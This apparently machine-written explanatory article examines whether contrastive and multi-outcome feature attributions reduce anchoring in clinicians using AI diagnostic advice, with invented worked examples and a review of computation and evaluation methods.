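# Contrasting attributions across alternative hypotheses, and whether they reduce anchoring in people who use AI advice

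## Anchoring on AI advice and the proposal to show several hypotheses

Contrasting attributions explain a machine-learning model's output by showing how the same inputs count towards several possible answers, or what separates one answer from another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) proposed them as a remedy for anchoring in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, using examples from medicine. Anchoring is the tendency of an initially presented value or answer to influence a later judgement more than its information warrants.

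A man with a history of heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. A decision-support system ranks heart failure as the most likely diagnosis and lists his breathlessness, low blood oxygen and history as supporting findings. The findings are accurate and fit heart failure, so the doctor sees nothing to object to, starts treatment and orders no further tests. But breathlessness and low oxygen also fit a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), a possibility the system did not show.

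This patient is fictional, but doctors seem to behave in much this way when the first suggestion comes from a colleague's note. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, studied patients with congestive heart failure who arrived at emergency departments short of breath. Where the initial triage note mentioned heart failure, physicians were less likely to test for pulmonary embolism, or slower to do it, than where the note left heart failure out. All the patients had the condition, so the note told the physician little that the medical history did not. (Some of the difference may still be legitimate, if whoever wrote the note tended to mention heart failure when the patient looked like a typical case of it.)

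### What an explanation of one answer leaves out

The list on the doctor's screen is a feature attribution, which shows how much each input feature raised or lowered a model's score for an outcome. An input feature is any single item that the model takes in, such as a blood pressure reading. Attributions are popular, but Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *Why these Explanations?*, a companion paper by the same four researchers, that they only indicate which inputs mattered, or whether their influence on an outcome was positive or negative. Each attribution is also specific to one outcome, so the numbers for the same patient change when the model scores a different outcome.

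The system in the example gave a one-sided explanation, meaning that it gave reasons only for the answer it recommended. A table with invented numbers shows what the doctor missed. Each number is how much a finding raised the model's score for the diagnosis at the top of the column.

| Finding | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| History of heart failure | +1.5 | +0.1 |
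| Fast heart rate | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| One swollen leg | +0.1 | +0.9 |

A doctor who sees only the heart failure column will take the low oxygen as good evidence of heart failure. Both columns together show that low oxygen supports the two diagnoses almost equally, so it barely helps the doctor choose between them. The swollen leg, which seemed unimportant in the heart failure column, is the strongest sign of a clot. The model would still rank heart failure first because its total is higher, but the doctor now has a reason to order a scan.

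The full table is a multi-outcome attribution, which shows separate feature attributions for several possible outcomes side by side. A difference attribution explains the gap between the model's scores for two outcomes. Here heart failure leads by 0.4 in total. The patient's history alone puts it 1.4 ahead, but the swollen leg and fast heart rate offset most of that lead.

Both forms rest on an older idea about what people want when they ask why. Wang and colleagues take it from the AI researcher Tim Miller, who had reviewed work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. On this account, a causal explanation contrasts a fact, the outcome being explained, with a foil, an alternative that somebody expected or found plausible. "Why heart failure?" usually means "why heart failure rather than something else?", and the useful answer depends on the alternative. Miller held that a plain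 attribution is not strictly a causal explanation, because it lists influences without picking out the causes that matter. Wang and colleagues agree but think that a broad list still gives people information they can use to judge.

Another way to answer the contrastive question is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest input change that would alter the prediction. For example, the system would have ranked embolism first if this man had no history of heart failure. A counterfactual has fewer items to read than an attribution, but it takes some effort for a doctor to reason about a hypothetical patient while treating a real one.

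### Anchoring and the errors it resembles

Anchoring became famous through an experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45 per cent in the group that got 65. The number was visibly random and gave no evidence about the answer, yet it shifted the median by 20 percentage points. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from an initial value, adjust away from it, and usually stop too soon.

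People can also anchor on a value they produce themselves. In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. A doctor can likewise anchor on her own first guess before an AI system offers one.

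Advice from an AI system differs in two ways from the anchor in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. First, the wheel's number carried no information, whereas a decent diagnostic model's answer carries a good deal, so a doctor may be right to move towards it. Only moving too far is anchoring, and judging what is too far requires some idea of how much weight the advice deserved. Second, diagnoses are categories rather than numbers. Tversky and Kahneman described adjustment from an anchor as something people usually do in numerical prediction, but there is no halfway point between heart failure and a blood clot at which a doctor could stop adjusting.

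Clinicians use "anchoring" more broadly, to mean holding to an initial diagnosis despite later evidence against it, or failing to look for such evidence. Wang and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. In their table of biases, they define anchoring as a skewed perception of a value caused by a supplied number. In the text, they describe a decision maker who fixates on a decision and stops exploring alternatives, which they call early closure. The broader use is reasonable, but it means that the results of fifty years of experiments with numbers do not necessarily apply to diagnoses.

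It is fairly clear that clinicians recognise anchoring in themselves. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, cite a survey in which 41 medical residents looked back on their own diagnostic errors and 88 per cent reported anchoring. They argue that AI recommendations act as anchors in the same way. However, people's recollections of their own mistakes are weak evidence of what caused them, and several other errors look much like anchoring to an observer.

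Automation bias is the concept closest to anchoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In automation bias the source is a machine, whereas an anchor can also come from a spun wheel, a triage note or the doctor's own thinking. Automation bias also covers cases with no obvious anchor, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no alarm went off.

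*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes confirmation bias as favouring information that agrees with existing beliefs and disregarding information that contradicts them, wherever the beliefs came from. A doctor who orders three more tests for heart failure and none for embolism shows this bias, but one who stops after reading the first line of the system's output may be anchored without it.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, whatever the reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, names automation bias as one possible cause. Anchoring is another, and so is sensible trust in a system that is usually right. Anchoring can also pull a person towards a correct answer, in which case there is no overreliance and nobody notices a problem.

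Researchers do not consistently distinguish anchoring, automation bias and over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) called the same kind of switch automation bias and found it at a rate of about 7 per cent. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate in view. They also treated anchoring as a facet of automation bias and used reliance on the automated estimate as a proxy for both.

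Whether doctors over-rely on AI advice because of anchoring matters for choosing a remedy, even though a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whatever its cause. Showing doctors a table of rival diagnoses at least targets the cause if they follow the system because its first answer kept them from considering others. But if they follow it because they think machines are infallible, they may simply believe the rival diagnoses too. Evidence of less overreliance is therefore not enough to show less anchoring.

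### The 2019 proposal

Wang and colleagues thought that designers of explainable AI chose their techniques by fashion or intuition, and wanted them to use a theory of human reasoning instead. They based their model of good reasoning on the hypothetico-deductive method, familiar from medical teaching, in which a person forms a hypothesis from the observations, works out what else should be true if it holds, then looks for findings that would refute it. They attributed bad reasoning to quick, intuitive thinking that interferes with this process. They took four biases from the clinical literature (representativeness, availability, anchoring and confirmation) and matched each with explanation techniques that might counter it.

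For anchoring, they turned to a review of how intensive-care doctors reason, Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet's *Understanding Decision Making in Critical Care* (2015). As Wang and colleagues report it, the review recommends pointing out that the findings may also indicate other hypotheses. Wang and colleagues suggest that software can do this by showing "input attributions for multiple outcomes". Their reasoning is that an anchored doctor has stopped exploring alternatives. Attributions for several diagnoses show her that the evidence also bears on those alternatives, so she may identify one she would otherwise have missed.

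The clinical advice was meant as training for doctors, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted to provide some of the help on the screen, as a "crutch" for validating one's thinking. This approach has some merit. Bach and colleagues describe a controlled trial in which medical students who had learned strategies for catching their own biases made no fewer diagnostic errors than students who had not. A prompt that appears with every case does not depend on anyone remembering a lesson.

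However, showing several hypotheses leaves out part of the advice behind it. In the paper's table, the same review's advice on anchoring is to avoid early closure and use laboratory tests to "prove" other leading diagnoses, which means getting new evidence. A multi-outcome attribution uses only the evidence already in the model, and can at most suggest which test to order. It also covers only the diagnoses that the model's designers trained it to predict. And if the interface still puts the top diagnosis first, users can still anchor on it before they see the alternatives. Wang and colleagues recommend showing findings before diagnoses as a remedy for confirmation bias, but this seems to bear on anchoring at least as directly.

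They offer two companion techniques derived from the premortem, an exercise devised by the psychologist Gary Klein in which people suppose that their favoured conclusion has turned out wrong and then work out why. One is a set of counterfactual rules, which show the doctor what slight differences in the inputs would have led to another diagnosis. The other is sensitivity analysis, in which the software varies the input values over a range and shows whether the primary diagnosis changes. If a slightly different heart rate would change it, the doctor has reason to be cautious.

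Both techniques make hypothetical changes to the patient's data, whereas a multi-outcome attribution leaves the data unchanged and varies the diagnosis being explained. Sensitivity analysis doesn't have to name an alternative diagnosis, so it can make a doctor less sure of heart failure without prompting her to consider embolism. It can also falsely reassure her, because a model's prediction can be stable but wrong.

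The paper argues for all of this but does not measure whether anchoring falls. The researchers built a prototype for intensive care and had 14 clinicians try it, but those sessions explored how people used the explanations and did not compare an anchored group with an unanchored one. The case for the remedy therefore depends on three questions that only experiments can answer.

Contrasting attributions might lead people to consider more alternatives, move away from wrong advice, and make better decisions. The first effect is the most direct claim in the proposal and the easiest to satisfy, since a person can glance at a second column and dismiss it. The second may not follow, because a doctor might consider embolism fairly and still settle on heart failure, out of habit or because the model still ranks it first. As for the third, a display that makes people doubt everything will move them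 away from good advice as well as bad, and whether that improves their decisions depends on how often the system is right. Even a real change in belief may not change the decision. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on doctors' judgements, but the treatments the doctors chose did not differ between high and low anchors.

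## How contrasting attributions are computed

The usual way to get a difference attribution is to subtract the foil's attributions from the fact's. Another invented patient has low blood oxygen, a fever and swollen legs, and a model scores her for pneumonia and for heart failure.

| Finding | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Fever | +1.5 | -0.5 | +2.0 |
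| Leg swelling | -0.2 | +1.2 | -1.4 |
| Total | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

As with the earlier patient, low oxygen would rank first in a one-sided explanation but barely separates the diagnoses. It contributes 2.0 of pneumonia's 3.3 points but only 0.2 points of its lead. The fever separates the diagnoses most, adding 2.0 points to the lead, while leg swelling subtracts 1.4.

Readers can calculate the last column from the two before it, but they can't recover those two values from the difference alone. A difference of +0.2 could come from 2.0 and 1.8, or from 0.3 and 0.1. Low oxygen is strong evidence for both diagnoses in the first case and weak evidence for both in the second. This doesn't matter to a doctor choosing between these two diagnoses, but it would matter to one considering a third.

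The table also relies on both scores starting from zero. Most attribution methods explain the difference between a score and a baseline, such as the model's average score over many patients. If pneumonia is more common and its average score is 0.5 higher, then 0.5 of its lead comes from the baseline, not from any finding. If a display omits the baseline, the findings can appear to account for the whole lead, even though part of it reflects how common the diseases are.

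### When subtraction is valid

Subtracting one hypothesis's attributions from another's is valid if the attribution method is linear in the model's output, because attributing the difference between the two scores then gives the same numbers as attributing each score and subtracting.

Shapley values, a popular method from game theory, are linear in this sense. To compute the value for one finding, the software adds the patient's findings to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when it adds that finding. If adding the fever in one order raises the pneumonia score by 1.6 and lowers the heart failure score by 0.3, the gap between them grows by 1.9. The same subtraction works in every order, so the fever's average effect on the gap equals its average effect on the pneumonia score minus its average effect on the heart failure score. In symbols,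 φ(f − g) = φ(f) − φ(g), where f and g are the two scores and φ is the attribution to one finding.

The argument holds only if the software treats absent findings the same way for both scores. If it fills the gaps with values from typical pneumonia patients in one column and typical heart failure patients in the other, the subtraction mixes two different comparisons. When there are many findings, the software can try only a sample of the orders, and if it draws a separate sample for each column, the noise may hide a difference as small as 0.2.

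Subtraction fails when the method first transforms each column non-linearly. Some methods set negative numbers to zero so that only supporting evidence is displayed. In the example, this removes the -0.5 and the -0.2, and the differences become +0.2, +1.5 and -1.2, which add up to 0.5 instead of 0.8. Other methods rescale each column so that its largest entry is 1. Low oxygen is the largest entry in both columns, so its difference becomes exactly zero.

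Methods that report only the size of an influence have a similar problem. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted one such method, the gradient norm. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and the norm adds up the sizes of its entries. Suppose the gradients for fact and foil are (3, -1) and (2, 1). Their norms are 4 and 3, which differ by 1, but the norm of the difference, (1, -2), is 3. Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the two outputs before computing the gradient and its norm.

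### Scores and probabilities

A classifier with several outcomes usually computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If pneumonia has a score of 3.3 and heart failure has a score of 2.5, the results are 27.1 and 12.2, and the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31.

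An attribution of the pneumonia probability depends on the heart failure score, while an attribution of the raw pneumonia score does not. A rise in the heart failure score lowers the pneumonia probability even if the pneumonia score stays the same.

Raw scores also have an arbitrary component, as Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out. Suppose someone alters the model so that low oxygen adds 5 extra points to every diagnosis. Its attributions become 7.0 and 6.8, and it now looks overwhelming in both columns. But softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so every probability stays exactly as it was, and the difference is still +0.2. Columns shown side by side can therefore mislead in a way that the difference column cannot. (This applies to softmax models. A model that estimates each disease separately, because a patient may have several, really would give both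 diseases a higher probability.)

An attribution of a softmax probability is already a contrast with all the other outcomes at once. Suppose the model also considers pulmonary embolism, with a score of 1.0 made up of +1.2 for low oxygen, -1.2 for fever and +1.0 for leg swelling. The probabilities are now 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06. Wang and Wang prove that the gradient of one class's probability is proportional to

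attribution for the fact − Σ (weight of each foil × attribution for that foil),

where a foil's weight is its share of the probability that the fact leaves over. Heart failure gets 0.82 here and embolism 0.18. The result is +0.3 for low oxygen, +2.1 for fever and -1.4 for leg swelling, which is close to the simple subtraction because heart failure is the only serious rival.

The constant of proportionality is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the fact. It is 0.23 when p is 0.65 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999, so an explanation based on the gradient of the probability shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain. An explanation based on the gap between two raw scores avoids this problem. The gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, regardless of the third diagnosis's score, so it is the more natural quantity to explain when a doctor asks about one particular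 alternative.

### Models with only two outcomes

Many models choose between two outcomes and produce a single score, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of one outcome's probability to the other's. Suppose a model only distinguishes pneumonia from heart failure and gives pneumonia log-odds of 0.8, the sum of attributions of +0.2 for low oxygen, +2.0 for fever and -1.4 for leg swelling. Swapping the outcomes inverts the ratio, which reverses the sign of its logarithm. The log-odds of heart failure are therefore -0.8, with attributions of -0.2, -2.0 and +1.4.

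The second attribution is the first with its signs reversed, so it adds no information. Subtracting the second from the first doubles each value in the first.

The second column could still change how people read the evidence. They may notice "leg swelling, +1.4 for heart failure" more readily than "leg swelling, -1.4". And if the original display listed only the findings that support pneumonia, as many do, the second column adds back a finding that the designer had left out. But in a two-outcome task, any effect on anchoring has to come from such differences in presentation, because the attributions for heart failure contain no information beyond the full set for pneumonia.

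A network can also handle two outcomes with two raw scores and softmax. Wang and Wang prove that, under the usual training procedure, the difference between the two sets of weights is equivalent to the weights of a single-score model. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found the same thing in practice. When they explained a language model's classifications of short texts as positive or negative, the words highlighted with and without an explicit foil agreed almost perfectly (0.99, where 1 is complete agreement).

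### Images

An attribution for an image is a heatmap that shows how much each region contributed to a class. Ordinary heatmaps often distinguish poorly between classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to both classes in a picture of a zebra and an elephant. This method passes a score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The two heatmaps were the same and highlighted both animals. The contrastive heatmap for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra.

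Wang and Wang's method, class-contrastive back-propagation, applies the weighted subtraction described two sections earlier to heatmaps. It can start from several existing techniques, of which Grad-CAM is the best known. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of maps, each showing where a visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a class's score with respect to each map, averages that gradient over the map to get a weight, and sums the weighted maps. It then normally sets negative regions to zero, but Wang and Wang skip this step because regions that count against a class are part of the contrast.

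The software could make a heatmap for every class and subtract the foils' weighted heatmaps from the fact's, but this would be slow with 200 classes. For Grad-CAM and most other gradient methods, the result is proportional to the heatmap for the softmax probability, so a single backward pass is enough.

In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the network gives a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 of being a northern fulmar and 0.221 of being a black-footed albatross. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the bird for both classes. Wang and Wang blurred the regions that counted against "albatross", which should make the albatross more likely. The albatross probability rose to 0.835 when they chose those regions with the contrastive heatmap, but fell below 0.05 when they used the ordinary one, because the blurring destroyed features that both species share.

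The researchers repeated this kind of test on five sets of very similar classes, such as birds, aircraft and cars. On the bird images, the second-ranked class had on average 29 per cent of the top two classes' combined probability. When the researchers blurred everything except the regions that supported that class according to Grad-CAM, its share rose to 41 per cent with ordinary heatmaps and 78 per cent with contrastive ones.

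Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, wrote their own code and got much the same pattern, with 46 and 76 per cent. They had to correct an equation in the original paper and learned from its authors that one reported setting was wrong. Their heatmaps also differed from the originals, with far larger negative regions. They extended the method to other techniques with mixed success. For example, they made FullGrad linear by removing a step that takes absolute values, but the resulting heatmaps were entirely negative and showed no contrast until they were rescaled.

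Eriksson and colleagues' most important finding for anchoring is that the weighted method offers little when the model is confident. Wang and Wang tested only images where the second class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues tested the rest, where the top class had an average probability of 0.985, and found that the supporting regions in the ordinary and contrastive heatmaps were about equally effective. When one class dominates, the remaining probability tends to be spread over many unlikely classes, whose heatmaps largely cancel out when the method averages them. Yet confident wrong answers are presumably the ones that most need a contrast. Eriksson and colleagues note that comparing the wrong class with the right one would still be useful in such cases, but someone would have to identify the right class first.

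#### Grouping the classes that a model confuses

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, argue that an explanation should cover all the leading classes, and that some contrasts are more useful than others. For one picture of two instruments, the network's five leading classes are cello (0.839), acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. Cello and violin are alternative labels for one instrument, and the other three classes are alternative labels for the other. Asking why the cello is not a banjo is not very informative, because the banjo label refers to the other instrument.

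The researchers' method, contrastive whole-output explanation, first identifies the classes the model confuses. They run the model on its training images and record the leading labels for each image. They then treat each list of labels as a short document and use a text-analysis technique to group labels that often occur together. This technique groups hare with wood rabbit because they look alike, and computer mouse with keyboard because they are often on the same desk.

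For a new image, the software takes the top labels, at most five in the experiments, and sorts them into these groups. It first subtracts the heatmap for all the other groups from the heatmap for one group, which shows where the object is. Then, within that region, it subtracts the heatmap for the rival classes from the heatmap for one class. For example, the evidence for cello over violin is the bottom of the instrument's body, and the evidence for violin over cello is the middle of the strings.

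A medical version might put pneumonia, heart failure and embolism in one group and a broken rib in another. It would have two weaknesses as a remedy for anchoring. First, both stages set negative values to zero, so the pneumonia display would omit leg swelling, and a doctor would have to look at the heart failure display to find it. Second, the leading classes would leave out any disease to which the model wrongly assigned a very low probability.

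Xie and colleagues tested whether people could match two heatmaps to the right two labels. They recruited 60 postgraduates who had trained image models and 60 first-year undergraduates who had not, and gave each person one kind of heatmap. With separate heatmaps for each class, the postgraduates were right 45 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They were right 57 per cent of the time with an earlier one-stage contrastive method and 83 per cent with the two-stage method. The undergraduates scored 40, 51 and 75 per cent respectively. So showing people ordinary attributions for two outcomes side by side, the literal form of the 2019 proposal, may give them almost no information about what separates the outcomes, at least for images.

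### Text

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, modify the model's internal representation of the input instead of subtracting finished attributions. A text classifier turns the input into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes each class's score by multiplying h by that class's weights and summing the results. The gap between the scores for fact and foil therefore depends only on h and on u, the difference between the two sets of weights. The part of h at right angles to the direction u adds the same amount to both scores, so Jacovi and colleagues discard it and keep the projection of h onto u.

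The method tests how much a part of the input, such as a word, matters for the contrast by removing it and computing how much the fact's share changes. The share is the fact's probability divided by the sum of the fact's and the foil's probabilities. In the pneumonia example, the share starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.23 without the fever, a change of 0.46, but only to 0.65 without the low oxygen. It rises to 0.90 without the leg swelling.

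The same measure can also show which alternatives a given input feature helps to rule out. Jacovi and colleagues tried this on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or is neutral. Such models are known to rely on word overlap, tending to predict "follows" when the second sentence repeats words from the first. The measure for overlap was 0.433 for "follows" against "neutral" but only 0.006 for "follows" against "contradicts". Overlap helped the model reject "neutral" but did almost nothing to help it reject "contradicts", which an ordinary attribution for "follows" would not have revealed. A doctor could similarly learn, for example, that a low oxygen level counts strongly against asthma but not against heart failure.

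Yin and Neubig applied contrastive attribution to language models, which predict the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the model GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary attribution mostly credits the word "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The contrastive method credits "dog" for the prediction of "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" for the prediction of "barking" rather than "walking".

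They also adapted two methods that, unlike the gradient norm, keep the sign of a word's influence. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient of the gap by the list of numbers that represents the word and adds up the products. Erasure deletes the word and measures how much the gap shrinks. This measures the effect directly, whereas gradients approximate it, but it requires running the model again for every word.

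Yin and Neubig tested whether the explanations helped people by asking 10 graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Across 4,000 answers, the students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. For erasure, the figures were 63.1 per cent with the ordinary version and 64.6 per cent with the contrastive one. Yin and Neubig report these small gains as statistically significant. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, the students were right about half the time with any of the explanations.

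### Contrasts with human rationales

Eberle and colleagues also tested whether people explain things contrastively, using 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. They asked some annotators to highlight the words that showed why the person was, for example, a nurse, and others to highlight those that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician.

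Annotators marked four words on average for the contrastive question, compared with eight for the plain one. In one biography of a surgeon, they marked "medical degree" for the plain question but not for the contrastive one, since a physician would have a degree too. But annotators answering different questions agreed about as well as those answering the same question.

The researchers then compared these highlights with attributions from the models. Contrastive attributions matched the human highlights no better than ordinary ones did, whichever question the people had answered, and agreement differed by at most 0.06. The two kinds of attribution also resembled each other, though how closely depended on the model. Their rank correlation on the biographies was around 0.9 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. They were most alike when the model was confident, which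 fits what Eriksson and colleagues later saw in images.

Eberle and colleagues conclude that humans do not necessarily explain contrastively. This seems fair for their task, but it does not show that contrastive attributions are redundant. The researchers compared only the top-scoring words with human highlights and ignored the scores themselves. If we did the same in the pneumonia example and kept two findings, we would get low oxygen and fever from both the plain attribution (+2.0 and +1.5) and the difference attribution (+0.2 and +2.0). The two would agree perfectly, even though low oxygen is the main reason in the first and practically irrelevant in the second. The researchers also acknowledge that their classes are few and quite distinct. A dentist and a psychologist have less in common than pneumonia and heart failure do, so a contrast has fewer shared findings to remove.

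### A classifier built for differential diagnosis

The methods so far explain a model that has already been trained. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) instead builds the contrast into a classifier for medical images. The system is designed to give its reasons in the form of a differential diagnosis, in which doctors weigh a diagnosis against its rivals.

The model starts from a general-purpose image network whose weights stay fixed. It then learns 144 visual concepts, such as a type of border or texture, without labels for those concepts. Each concept has a presence between 0 and 1 in a given image and a weight for each diagnosis. A diagnosis's score is the sum of each concept's presence times its weight, plus a constant. For example, a concept might have a presence of 0.8 and weights of 1.5 for a benign keratosis (a harmless skin growth) and 0.5 for an actinic keratosis (a precancerous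 one). It would add 1.2 to the first score and 0.4 to the second, a contribution of 0.8 in favor of the benign keratosis.

A doctor cannot weigh 144 contributions, so the system groups the concepts into a small number of axes, each with two poles that favour different groups of diagnoses. It divides each concept among the poles in shares that add up to one, so grouping neither loses nor double-counts evidence. The axes' contributions to the gap between two diagnoses therefore add up exactly to that gap, apart from the constants. This difference attribution is exact by construction, whereas methods that summarise a finished model in terms of concepts usually leave some of its score unexplained.

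Huang and colleagues report that this does not reduce accuracy. On five kinds of medical image, their system was more accurate than the other models they tested on the same fixed network, though on chest X-rays it trailed the best specialised systems by 1 to 3 points. The axes also exposed misleading cues. When the researchers planted a cue that predicted the diagnosis in training but was unrelated to the disease, it appeared on a single axis. Removing that axis raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where the cue suggested the wrong diagnosis.

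The arithmetic is exact, but the meaning assigned to each pole may not be. The software names the poles afterwards by having another model match clinical terms to sample images. It keeps a term only if the match is statistically significant and holds up on further images. A name can still be wrong, and a doctor would have no easy way to notice.

### Choosing the foil

Every pairwise method needs a foil, and the choice of foil can greatly change the explanation. Low oxygen favors pneumonia over heart failure by only 0.2, but over embolism by 0.8.

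The simplest class to contrast with the model's prediction is the runner-up, the class that the model ranks second. It is the closest competitor to the prediction, and choosing it requires no input from the user. But Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, object that the runner-up may not be the alternative the person had in mind. Wang and Wang's weighting avoids picking one class, but the model's output still determines which alternatives count.

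When the user names the foil, the explanation answers the question she has. She can also ask about a disease that the model ranks low, provided that the model can score it. But someone who has anchored on pneumonia may have no other diagnosis in mind to ask about. A system can avoid this problem by asking for her diagnosis before it reveals the model's. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to dislike receiving AI support after they have decided.

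One solution is to predict the foil. One model recommends an answer, and a second predicts what an average person would choose in the same case. The software picks out the points on which the two choices differ, and a language model puts those differences into words. Its developers built it for an exercise recommendation task and found in an experiment that it improved people's own later decisions more than one-sided explanations did.

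A predicted human error is a good foil for teaching, where one can usually assume that the system is right. That assumption is more dangerous when the aim is to reduce anchoring. If the correct diagnosis is heart failure but the model favours pneumonia, the system may correctly predict that a doctor would choose heart failure and then give her reasons not to. Showing the evidence in both directions would reduce this risk.

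None of these rules accounts for how bad it would be to miss the alternative. In the example, embolism has a probability of only 0.06, so the runner-up rule would choose heart failure as the foil instead. Yet doctors order tests for diagnoses like embolism at much lower probabilities, because an untreated clot can kill. A designer could choose the foil by multiplying each diagnosis's probability by the harm of overlooking it, though somebody would have to put numbers on the harms.

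### Testing faithfulness to the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to people. It can be one without the other. For example, a heatmap that neatly outlines a bird looks convincing even if the model relied on the branch.

The standard test removes the features an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes as it should. For a contrastive explanation, the fact should become less likely and the foil more likely. Xie and colleagues combine the two probabilities into one score by multiplying the fact's probability by one minus the foil's. They then delete pixels in order of importance and measure how fast the score falls. It fell faster with their two-stage heatmaps than with separate ones in both networks they tried.

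Wang and Wang ran a test in the opposite direction, changing each pixel very slightly in the way the explanation indicated would favour the fact. Contrastive explanations raised the fact's probability and the model's accuracy most. Ordinary explanations raised its raw score more, as Eriksson and colleagues confirmed. Ordinary attributions are therefore faithful to the score of one class, which is different from its lead over the others.

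This also means the test favours the contrastive method. Eriksson and colleagues point out that an explanation computed from the probability will do better than one computed from the score when the test measures the probability. Deletion tests have another weakness. A picture with holes in it is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may change for that reason alone. Wang and Wang tried three ways of filling the holes to see whether the choice mattered. Jacovi and colleagues used language models whose training had included blanked-out words.

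Tests with a known answer avoid both problems. Jacovi and colleagues inserted artificial words that gave away the class into the training texts, and checked that their method found them. Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences where grammar determines which earlier word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive explanations ranked the decisive word higher overall, while ordinary ones did not always beat random numbers. The grammar test can still mislead, because a model can get the grammar right for the wrong reason, and a faithful explanation would then fail the test.

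Some researchers also ask users how they feel about the explanations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, report that people were significantly more confident when they saw contrastive heatmaps than standard ones. Users' confidence doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, and a doctor who has anchored on the wrong diagnosis is already too confident.

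## Explanations that set out a case for and against each option

The attributions described so far measure changes in a model's score, so a doctor has no outside standard for judging whether +0.9 for a swollen leg is a lot. A weight of evidence is easier to check because it compares two frequencies that she could in principle look up. It is the logarithm of how much likelier a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

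weight of evidence = log [ P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | not hypothesis) ]

Here P(finding | hypothesis) means the probability of the finding among cases where the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding is equally common whether or not the hypothesis is true. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it in the twentieth century. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposed using it to explain machine-learning predictions.

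### Adding weights to the prior odds

In an invented example, one in five breathless patients at a clinic has a pulmonary embolism, so the prior odds (the odds before considering the findings) are 1 to 4. One patient has a swollen leg, which is six times as common in patients with an embolism as in those without, and a cough with phlegm, which is half as common. Under Bayes' rule, the doctor multiplies the prior odds by these two likelihood ratios, 6 and 0.5, to get the posterior odds. Adding the logarithms of the prior odds and the two ratios gives the logarithm of the posterior odds.

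| | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.25 | -1.39 |
| Swollen leg | 6 | +1.79 |
| Cough with phlegm | 0.5 | -0.69 |
| Posterior odds | 0.75 | -0.29 |

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43 per cent.

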